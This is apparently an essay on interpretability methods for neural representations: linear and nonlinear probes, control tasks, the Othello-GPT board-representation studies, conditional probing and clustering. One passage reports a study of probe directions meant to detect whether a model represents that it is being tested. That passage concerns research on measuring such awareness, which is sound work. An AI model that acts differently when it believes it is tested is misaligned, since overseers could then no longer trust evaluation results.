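# How to study neural representations without a hypothesis about their structure

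## What a probe measures and what it presupposes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. The steps are grouped into layers, and each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them and passes on a new list. A language model works on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one list per token, called the layer's activation for that token. In commonly studied models, an activation holds a few thousand numbers, none of them labeled. Someone who looks at the activation for "dog" sees nothing that means noun, animal or the one performing the action. Yet activations often do contain this kind of information in some form, and the way they encode it is the network's representation of the input.

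A probe is a small second model that a researcher trains to predict one chosen property of the input from a network's activations alone, without changing the network. The method came from neuroscience. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), researchers in the 2000s trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity, and around 2016 several groups applied the idea to artificial networks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls probing a standard tool for finding safety-relevant concepts in language models, such as the tendency to refuse a request. It also notes that methods of this type need labelled data for each concept and cannot discover features that nobody knew about. This restriction matters most when no good description of the representation exists, and it follows from how researchers build a probe.

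### Building a linear probe

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example "The cat meows for dinner", for which the correct word-class labels are determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. To find out whether a layer's activations carry this information, a researcher does four things.

1. Run a body of text through the frozen network (no weight in it changes) and save the activation of every token at one layer.
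2. Attach to each saved activation a label from outside the network, usually the work of human annotators.
3. Fit a classifier that takes the activation and returns a label.
4. Test the classifier on activations from text that played no part in the fitting.

The simplest classifier for the third step is linear:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the activation, A is a table of weights with one row per label, and b holds one number per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, using the weights in that label's row of A, plus the label's number in b. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels get high probability. With two labels, the formula simplifies to p = sigmoid(w·h + b), and the probe is one direction w in the space of activations plus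 a threshold.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on labels that came from an experiment. They had two language models answer questions by writing out their reasoning. They then pasted the activation at each token of that reasoning into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled the activation 1 if the model then answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The tokens of one chain of reasoning closely resemble each other, so a random split would have put near-copies of the test items in the training data. To avoid this, they divided the data by question into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four.

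The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because only 17% of the activations from LLaMA 3.1 8B rescued the answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been 83% accurate. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

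### The label scheme as a structural hypothesis

John Hewitt's essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains how probing replaces a broad hypothesis with a narrower one. The broad hypothesis is that the network has developed a notion of property Y without being taught it, which nobody can test directly. The probe tests whether the activations have features predictive of Y that a particular family of functions can extract, given a particular training procedure and dataset, and whether the result holds on new examples and beats a baseline. The researcher therefore has to specify Y before running the test. Ivanova and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a probe, which says that the target features must be defined independently of the system under study.

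Semantic roles show how much a probe can presuppose. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event, roughly who acts and who is acted on. In "Ann broke the window", Ann is the agent and the window is the patient. In "The window broke", the window is still the patient, although it is now the grammatical subject. These examples are uncontroversial, but linguists disagree about the full set of roles, and *A Matter of Framing* (2020) describes four rival schemes. PropBank numbers the core roles from Arg0 to Arg5, and their meaning depends on the sense of the verb. VerbNet has about thirty roles, each defined the same way for every verb. FrameNet defines roles separately for each type of situation. The fourth scheme, which follows the linguist David Dowty, replaces role categories with a bundle of properties for each participant.

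Pairing the same saved activations with four different columns of labels can thus yield four different probes. Each column is a structural hypothesis, a claim made before the test about what the representation encodes and in what form. The softmax in the formula above spreads all its probability over the labels supplied, so the probe has no output for any other way the network might sort participants.

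These hypotheses are also symbolic, meaning that they describe a sentence in discrete parts and relations. For example, a participant either is Arg0 or is not, and Arg0 is the same symbol wherever it occurs. Syntax trees and logical rules are symbolic too. Activations are lists of real numbers in which many kinds of information mix, so a network could represent agency as a matter of degree, combine it with being alive, or not represent it separately at all. The property bundles make the categories less strict, but a linguist still chose the properties.

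A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence for one labeling scheme over another when the two schemes label most examples the same way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes can identify the subject, verb and object of simple sentences from the activations with high accuracy. In sentences like "Ann broke the window", the subject is also the agent, so a probe for agents would presumably do about as well. We couldn't tell from either result which distinction the network represents, if either.

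The probe's functional form adds a second assumption. A linear probe can only find a property that the network represents linearly, along directions or flat subspaces. Davies and Khakzar give arguments for both linear and more flexible probes. A classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by its last layer, which favours linear probes there. Earlier layers don't have to meet this requirement, and the network as a whole is highly nonlinear, which favours more flexible probes. Ivanova and colleagues hold that when the aim is to find out how a network organises a property, the probe's functional form is the hypothesis, and a simple form makes the discovery more interesting.

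### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Some of the information that a researcher finds with a flexible probe may be in the probe's own weights rather than in the representation. Hewitt's essay compares this to training a network to classify photographs, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera learned to classify them. In the lecture slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts makes the same criticism, that probing is hard to tell apart from ordinary supervised learning with an unusual choice of input.

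The typical shortcut in language data is word identity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" a verb because it has memorised the label for that word, without using the word's role in the sentence. This is easy because a word can nearly always be identified from its activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 word-class tags and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "walk" is assigned the preposition tag, it is tagged as a preposition in every sentence. No network can have encoded this random assignment in advance, so a probe's accuracy on the control task comes from recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity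 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results for its first layer (in per cent, selectivity in points):

| Probe | Word classes | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
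| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets the probe compute intermediate values before it scores the labels. Adding one raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed a good part of the gain on random labels, but dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real labels and 93.0 on the random ones.

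Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer sits closer to the raw words, so its lead could come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of word classes. Hewitt and Liang said only that the result reopens the question of which layer is better, and I think they were right to be careful.

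Pimentel and colleagues criticised the control task in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one tag in the task. The best way to solve such a task is purely to memorise each word's tag, and the task is not much like language. Selectivity therefore measures a probe against only one shortcut, memorising words, and other data allow other shortcuts.

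Activations from early in a chain of reasoning rescue the answer more often than later ones, so Mehrafarin and Konstas designed their controls around position. One control gave each position a fixed random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so the probe could learn only each position's success rate. For LLaMA, the real probe reached 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls, so position accounts for only part of the score.

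### Effort, and what the input already contained

Another family of measures captures how hard it is for a probe to reach a given accuracy. The crudest version cuts the training data, on the assumption that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a rule that the activations make plain than to memorise arbitrary pairs. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a more principled version in 2020, based on description length. Suppose that a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover the labels. In the online form, the sender transmits the labels for a small first block outright, and both sides train the same probe on that block. Each label in the next block then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Both sides retrain on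 everything sent so far and continue. A probe that learns the rule early yields a shorter code than one that has to memorise, even if both end at the same accuracy. Ivanova and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking whether features can be extracted to asking how easily they can be extracted.

Pimentel and colleagues also raised an objection that applies whichever control is used. If every input produces a distinct activation, the activation contains all the information in the input, and a strong enough probe can recover any property that could be computed from the text. Later layers get their information from earlier ones, so anything such a probe can decode late in the network can also be decoded early. Neuroscientists know this problem from the retina, whose signals can in principle be used to decode objects even though the retina does not recognise them. Whether a property is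 encoded then has the same answer at every layer, so the useful question is how easily a given kind of decoder can extract it.

Linear probes are often used to approximate what later layers can read from a representation, because a later layer could compute the same weighted sum. The approximation is rough, since later layers do more than take weighted sums. A failed linear probe is therefore only weak evidence that later layers cannot read the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point.

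A network may not use information that a probe can easily read from it. Potts describes a small network that takes three numbers, x, y and z. One internal unit holds x + y, a second holds z, and a third holds the full sum. The output copies the third unit and multiplies the other two by zero. Probes would recover x + y and z perfectly from the first two units, even though neither unit affects the output. Claims about use therefore require an intervention on the activations.

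### How researchers check probes now

Work from 2026 has shifted focus from the probe's capacity to its training data. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, starts with a calculation. Let T be the target property and N a nuisance, another property that tends to accompany it, both equal to 0 or 1. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + 0.5N. The second scores positives 1 or 1.5 and negatives 0 or 0.5, so it ranks every positive above every negative, as the first does. Both have a perfect AUROC, but the second probe's score changes when only N changes.

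Klein then measured the effect in real probes, including probes that separate surgeons' biographies from nurses'. In 90% of the training data, gender matched the occupational stereotype. On Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of the 70 standard probes were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC, but swapping only the gender in the text shifted their occupation scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions. Training on data without the correlation mostly removed the systematic shift. This remedy requires identifying the nuisance variable first, and Klein leaves open how sensitive the probes are to unexamined ones.

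Even for a fixed concept, a probe's results can depend on how the prompts used to build it are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied attempts to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. These attempts take the mean activation on prompts that announce a test, subtract the mean on prompts that read like ordinary use, and score how well the resulting direction separates new cases. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind of prompt and tested every pairing, keeping the task text identical. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 when only the wording of the ordinary-use prompt changed. Each correlation rests on only four models, but two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations. Noël presents this as a fault in the measurement and takes no position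 on whether models represent being tested.

What a truth probe learns also depends on its training examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to classify unambiguous statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. Earlier truth probes had failed on simple negations, which suggested that they had learned something correlated with truth in their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites that failure as its reason for prioritizing transfer to new kinds of data over accuracy on data like the training set.

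All these checks evaluate the probe or its training examples and take the choice of categories as given. A control task uses the real task's label set by construction. Description length is computed for whatever labels the researcher supplies. Klein's edits hold the target fixed, and a transfer test measures whether the same labels still work elsewhere. A probe can therefore pass all of these checks with categories that divide the data where the network does not.

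### Predictive and descriptive analysis

*Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) distinguishes two ways of studying a representation. Predictive analysis starts with categories and measures how well the activations predict them; probing is the main example. Descriptive analysis starts with the activations and looks for categories in them, using clustering, visualisation or correlations.

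Predictive methods work for any property with labelled data, but they track only categories that somebody defined beforehand. Descriptive methods can find patterns that nobody had proposed. When they recover a familiar category, the evidence is stronger than a probe's because they found it without labels. However, researchers can't choose which patterns these methods find. Clusters tend to follow the largest differences among activations, which in language models often reflect the word itself or its dictionary sense, so clustering may miss a finer distinction such as agent versus patient.

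The choice between the two depends on whether the researcher has labels. With labels, supervised methods often detect a named concept better than sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports this result but still prefers autoencoders for exploratory work, where there is no named concept to train a probe on.

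## Reading a probe result when the labels may not fit the model

If a linear probe for agents does no better than its baseline, the activations may not carry the information, or they may carry it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. It's also possible that the network sorts participants by a different distinction that overlaps with agency without matching it, such as whether they move under their own power.

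When a simple probe fails, researchers usually try a more flexible one. If that works, the network may encode agents nonlinearly, as researchers conclude, or the probe may have built their categories out of different ones that the network uses. Its success therefore doesn't show that the labels were right. A simple probe's success is ambiguous too, because the probe may have found only something that accompanies the property in the data.

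These explanations are hard to separate in language because nobody knows the right categories. Researchers had a better chance of separating them in the board game Othello, where a short program can compute the correct labels.

### The Othello experiments

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

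In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello, given only the list of earlier moves. Its top prediction broke the rules 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

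They then tested whether the activations encoded the board, using probes that labeled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the lowest error on an untrained copy of the network, 26.7%. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but more than 25% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

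Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore mine on black's turns and yours on white's. With these labels, a linear probe was enough. The table gives the lowest error at any layer, in per cent:

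| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tried | 0.4 |

### Why colour defeats a linear probe

The reason is easy to work out by hand. Take one occupied square, and suppose that the activations contain two numbers. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 on white's turns and 0 on black's. There are four cases, which we can take as equally likely:

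| m (mine) | t (white to move) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Black |
| 0 | 0 | White |
| 1 | 1 | White |
| 0 | 1 | Black |

The disc is black exactly when m and t differ, a relation called exclusive-or. A linear probe computes a score a·m + b·t + c and answers "black" if the score is above zero. To get all four cases right, it would need:

- a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, for the two black cases
- c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0, for the two white cases

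Adding the two conditions for black gives a + b + 2c > 0. Adding the two for white gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no linear probe gets more than three cases right. Setting a = b = 1 and c = −0.5 gets three right. A probe for "mine" can use the score m − 0.5, which classifies all four cases correctly.

Adding a hidden layer to the probe removes this obstacle. Let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The score ReLU(m + t) − 2·ReLU(m + t − 1) is 1 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones, so two hidden units are enough to turn "mine" into colour. In this example, the probe computes the exclusive-or itself from the m and t that the network represents.

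The ceiling of three in four is unrelated to the 75% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues measured for linear colour probes. A probe trained in the usual way on these four cases wouldn't reach three, because its best fit is a = b = c = 0, which gives every case a probability of one half. The measured accuracy is above 50% because it includes empty squares, which are easy to read linearly. Empty squares fall from 60 of 64 to almost none over a game, so they make up a little under half the total. A probe that got all of them right and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%.

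The same table suggests a check for a failed linear probe. On black's turns, colour and "mine" are the same label, and on white's turns they are opposites. Separate linear probes for black's and white's turns should therefore both succeed, even though a single probe for all turns fails. If a probe works only after the data is split by a second variable, the label probably combines that variable with whatever the network encodes.

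### Interventions did not settle the labels

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe's output showed a chosen disc in the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with averages of 0.06 and 2.59.

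Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and averaged 0.10 errors. Interventions worked under both label schemes because, when the turn is fixed, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing it from "mine" to "yours" (or the reverse). The interventions are good evidence that the network uses information about the board, but they couldn't have revealed the mismatch in the labels.

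The network's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence, provide better evidence for "mine". Some attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues call the episode an example of "projecting our preconceptions". They also doubt that the question of whether an encoding is linear always has a right answer. Suppose a network computes gravity, and one of its units holds the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. "Present in another form" and "cut into other categories" can therefore describe the same encoding. The choice still matters in practice, because using "mine" and "yours" let one vector addition replace several rounds of optimisation.

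### What later work disputes

Later work has supported the relabelling. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on an Othello model with a single layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe might have computed the board by itself. That seems unlikely for the whole board, since the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, but the exclusive-or step is a small example of this problem.

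Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retested the probes against a floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input without using the network. For Othello, the description covered which player had placed each disc and how long ago, but left out all the flips. This alone gave 80% accuracy on colour. The linear colour probe scored 74%, so it offered no evidence that the network tracks flips. For the other probes, Garg calculated how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score they closed:

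share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The nonlinear colour probe scored 89% and recovered 45% of the gap. The linear probe for the relative labels, "mine" and "theirs", scored 99% and recovered 92% of the gap, from a floor of 81%. Both shares are probably too low because Garg trained on fewer positions than the original studies, but the case for a board representation is clearly strongest under the relative labels.

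The larger dispute is about how much of the network's play its internal board model explains. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network updates the board and then computes the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, more often towards the end of the game. Editing the board still changed the predictions in those positions, so the network may use the board alongside simpler shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likewise describes an internal board model mixed with brittle heuristics, which only partly explains the network's behaviour.

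Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are more sceptical. They adapted networks to small tasks that gave each distinct board a random label, 0 or 1. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The Othello models did this only weakly, and generalised more by which moves were legal next. The test depends only on whether two boards are equal, so the result is the same whether the squares are labelled black and white or mine and yours. The result doesn't contradict the interventions, because Vafa and colleagues measured what a network learns easily on a new task, while the interventions measured what the original network uses on the old one.

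Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the board model but distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how the representation is arranged overall. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that a linear map could align one model's activations with another's, sometimes without paired examples. They consider this stronger evidence than probing. However, all seven models learned from the same kind of data, so the match could also come from other structure they share, including the sets of legal moves that Vafa and colleagues found.

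### When the score looks good, or bad

Garg's floors also help in reading a successful probe. Garg revisited a study by Chen and colleagues, who had trained probes on a Llama-2 chat model to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. A classifier that counted words and short letter sequences in the same conversations reached 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and a Llama-2 chat model had written the conversations by playing users with the given attributes, and the wording revealed those attributes. The network may still represent its users, but these scores can't show that it does.

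A new dataset can separate the property a probe is meant to detect from another property that accompanies it in the original data. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including some of the form "x is larger than y". A classifier can label these statements with 99% accuracy from their wording alone. Garg tested a classifier that had learned from this wording on "smaller than" statements, where the same cue indicates the opposite answer, and it got every one wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 got 7% right, far below chance, which suggests that it too had learned something about the order of the numbers instead of truth. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right.

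Training on both kinds of number statement removed most of the problem. Probes on both models then reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, while the wording classifier was at chance. This is much better evidence that the models represent truth, although the probes could still be detecting some other property that the two datasets share.

A low score may come from the data instead of the network. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, and probed them for a quantity that depends on how much the studies truly differ. On unfamiliar, noisier studies, the probe's R² (the share of the variation in the target that it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best R² possible from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. As a share of the distance from the floor to this ceiling, the probe's score rose from 78% to 82%. The networks'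 predictions did get worse, but the lower R² was not evidence of a worse representation.

Researchers can set a ceiling like this only when they know how the data arose. For the published language-model probes, Garg had to use a perfect score as the ceiling.

### Does one label scheme add anything to another?

Sometimes a researcher has two candidate label schemes and wants to know whether the activations support the second one beyond what the first already explains. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide a way to measure this. They train one probe on a baseline B, train another on B together with the activations R, and subtract:

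gain = Perf([R; B]) − Perf(B)

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example in which probes tag the word classes in a sentence. A baseline probe that sees only each word's identity tags 75% of the words correctly. It gets one use of "record" wrong because the word appears as both a noun and a verb, and the probe gives it its most common tag both times. Suppose a representation encodes a word's class only when it is not that word's most common one. A probe that sees only this representation is 25% accurate, so an ordinary comparison puts it 50 points below the baseline. A probe that sees both the word's identity and the representation is 100% accurate, a gain of 25 points over the baseline, because the representation holds exactly the information the baseline lacked.

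Hewitt and colleagues used word vectors from the network's input layer as their baseline. This helped clarify whether ELMo's first layer really represents word classes better than its second, which control tasks had left open. Conditioning on the input layer cut the first layer's lead roughly in half, so word identity accounted for only part of the lead.

The baseline can also be a column of labels. To compare subjects with agents, a researcher can let B record whether each participant is the grammatical subject and train both probes to predict whether it is the agent. A gain near zero means that this type of probe can extract nothing about agency from the activations beyond what follows from being the subject. A clear gain means that the activations help separate Ann in "Ann broke the window" from the window in "The window broke", although both are subjects. The researcher can then swap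 the baseline and the target. If the activations improve predictions of agency given subjecthood, but not of subjecthood given agency, the representation follows the agent labels more closely. The data must include enough sentences in which the two sets of labels disagree, since otherwise the baseline alone predicts the target almost perfectly.

One limit on what a gain can show is that it depends on the type of probe. In the four Othello cases, when the turn is the baseline and colour is the target, the activations contain "mine", which together with the turn determines the colour completely. A linear probe still gains zero bits, while a probe with two hidden units gains a full bit.

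The size of a gain is also hard to interpret without knowing the largest gain possible. In Garg's simulated studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 as the data became noisier, but stayed at 95% of the maximum possible. The comparison covers only the schemes that somebody thought to include, so both schemes could show a gain while the network uses a third.

### Without an agreed definition

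Two equivalent descriptions of an Othello board gave opposite results with a linear probe, even though everyone agrees on what the board is. Choosing labels is harder for language. Pavlick (2021), in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, points out that asking how well a network encodes semantic structure presupposes a definition of it, and that linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have not agreed on one. Studies therefore differ in what they count as evidence.

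Pavlick gives an example from BERT, a language model from 2018, whose activations for a single sense of the word "arms" form separate clusters for affectionate contexts ("swooped up into her arms") and unpleasant ones ("handcuffed arms"). This split counts as an error if the standard is a dictionary's list of senses. But Pavlick argues that we can't yet tell whether it is a fault or an improvement, because nobody has established whether the dictionary or the network is closer to how people represent word meanings.

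Pavlick's strongest conclusion is about composition, the way word meanings combine into the meaning of a sentence. Pavlick argues that without a precise account of how we expect humans to combine meanings, researchers can't make claims, "positive or negative", about networks as models of compositional meaning. Networks do badly on many tests of composition, but at best a failure shows that the network doesn't implement one existing theory. It may still have a different scheme that works, and people's own judgments don't always follow the theories either.

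Pavlick therefore separates two projects. One is to test whether a network implements a particular theory, which the researcher must state clearly in advance. The other is to develop a new theory from what the network does, and that theory must make predictions that can be tested in experiments with people. Pavlick thinks both are worthwhile, but that in most studies, researchers don't make clear which one they are pursuing.

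Some conclusions about meaning are still possible. Pavlick judges the evidence on word meaning to be more positive than negative, and a probe for PropBank's roles can still show how well the activations predict those roles. But that result doesn't support the general claim that the network does, or does not, represent who did what to whom.

### Choosing a method from what is available

An investigator without a trustworthy label scheme often has other information to start from. In Othello, the training data contained a clue, because the two players alternate turns and follow the same rules. Nanda and colleagues remark that the labels "mine" and "yours" look perfectly sensible in hindsight. The table matches each kind of information to a method that uses it.

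| What the investigator has | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| A coarse label, such as "these two words are related somehow" | Train a probe on the coarse label and let it sort the positive examples into latent classes, categories that it forms by itself |
| A logical rule, such as "a statement and its negation can't both be true" | Search for a direction whose scores obey the rule, without labeling any statement as true |
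| The parts of each input, but not the way the network combines them | Fit a formula that rebuilds the activations from the parts, and learn each part's role from the fit |
| Knowledge of the process that produced the training data | Work out what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and look for it in the activations |
| A puzzling behaviour | Compare activations from cases with and without the behaviour, and treat the difference as a concept that may have no name |
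| None of these | Look at which activations are similar and what clusters or shapes they form, split them into features with a sparse autoencoder, or have a language model describe them |

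## Looking first at similarity, clusters and shape

Researchers can measure the distance between two activations without a label scheme or a theory of what the inputs mean. They studied networks this way long before probes became common, by grouping activations that lay close together and then looking at which inputs were in each group.

### Elman's word classes

Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a text. A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and takes its own previous activation as part of the next input. This one had a vocabulary of 29 words and an activation of 150 numbers. A program filled in sentence templates to produce 10,000 training sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", which were run together without breaks. Each word entered the network as 31 digits, all 0 except for a 1 in a position unique to that word,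 so the encoding made "woman" no more similar to "man" than to "smash".

After six passes through the text, Elman stopped the training, ran the text through once more and saved the activation at every word. He then averaged each word's activations over all its contexts and grouped the 29 averages into a tree by similarity. One main branch held the verbs and the other held the nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into people and animals, and the animals into large and small.

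### How clustering and principal components work

A made-up example shows how such a tree comes about, and what it can hide. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and take four occurrences of two words:

| Occurrence | Activation |
|---|---|
| "boy" as subject | (5, 1) |
| "boy" as object | (5, −1) |
| "girl" as subject | (−5, 1) |
| "girl" as object | (−5, −1) |

Hierarchical clustering builds the tree from the bottom:

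1. Put every activation in a group by itself.
2. Work out what it would cost to merge each pair of groups. A common choice is Ward's criterion, where the cost is the increase in the total squared distance between activations and the centre of their group.
3. Merge the cheapest pair, and repeat until one group is left.
4. Cut the tree at a chosen number of groups.

Merging the two "boy" activations puts the centre at (5, 0), a distance of 1 from each, so the sum of squared distances is 1² + 1² = 2. Merging the two subjects puts the centre at (0, 1), a distance of 5 from each, so the sum is 50. The clustering therefore merges activations of the same word first, and a cut into two groups puts "boy" in one and "girl" in the other. These groups don't show the difference between subject and object, although a linear probe could read it from the second number without error.

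Principal component analysis identifies directions instead of groups. It subtracts the mean activation, finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers usually keep the first few directions and plot the activations along them. In the example, the variance is 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first component explains 25/26, or 96%, of the variance. A plot of that component alone would separate "boy" from "girl" but put subjects exactly on top of objects.

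Principal components therefore favour large differences, just as clusters do. Elman's network had the same pattern as the example. When Elman clustered all of the more than 27,000 individual activations, every occurrence of a word landed in that word's branch. Inside the "boy" branch, occurrences at the start of a sentence, where the noun is the subject in these sentences, were mostly grouped apart from those at the end, where it is the object. The "girl" branch divided in the same way. The tree separated subjects from objects only below the level of individual words.

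Michael and colleagues warned about this failure. One remedy is to subtract each word's mean activation before clustering. In the example, that leaves only (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are the two roles. But the investigator has to know what to subtract, and that is already a small hypothesis about what the activations contain. Another remedy is to use a coarse label to guide the grouping.

### Explaining a network after training it

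In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark asked what kind of explanation work like Elman's could provide. He started with competence theories, such as a grammar for a language, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem but leave open how anyone computes it. Clark observed that classical cognitive scientists expect the actual processing to draw on knowledge of the theory. On the standard view of neural networks, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour but doesn't explain it, because the network doesn't work by using knowledge of the theory.

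Clark proposed a fully interpreted cluster analysis as the missing explanation. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, quotes him as calling it the "nearest connectionist analogue" to a competence theory. Green (1994), reviewing Clark's later book *Associative Engines*, describes this approach as reversing the usual order. Classical researchers begin with abstract principles and look for mechanisms that could carry them out. Clark would first train a network on the raw data without assuming any principles, then use clustering and principal components to derive principles that describe what the network does.

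Green asked why anyone should assume that the bottom level is a neural network, unless they already favoured that view. The objection is reasonable for explanations of the human mind, but it doesn't apply to explanations of a neural network.

Clark himself warned against treating the statistical analysis as the real explanation, since it leaves out how the system changes over time. Elman had the same worry, because a tree of separate activations loses their order. He suggested following the activations along their principal components as the network reads.

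Clusters that don't match a grammar are poor evidence that a network has failed to learn the language. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained Elman's type of network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows in which each path spells out a permitted string. When the network had only as many hidden units as the task required, its activations came to correspond to the nodes. But the network could also recognise the strings perfectly without that correspondence.

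### Clusters in the network and clusters in the text

Elman reports in a footnote that Tony Plate pointed out a danger in averaging each word's activations. The activation at a word depends heavily on the words before it, and words of the same category follow the same kinds of words, so their averages would be alike even if the network had learned nothing. Plate proposed clustering individual occurrences to see whether each stayed closest to others of the same word. Elman's larger analysis passed this check, though I think an untrained copy of the network would have been a more direct control.

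Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. In the resulting tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been. Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unknown word from its context. Since the network had learned nothing about "zog", the result also illustrates how much of a word's place in the tree can come from the words before it.

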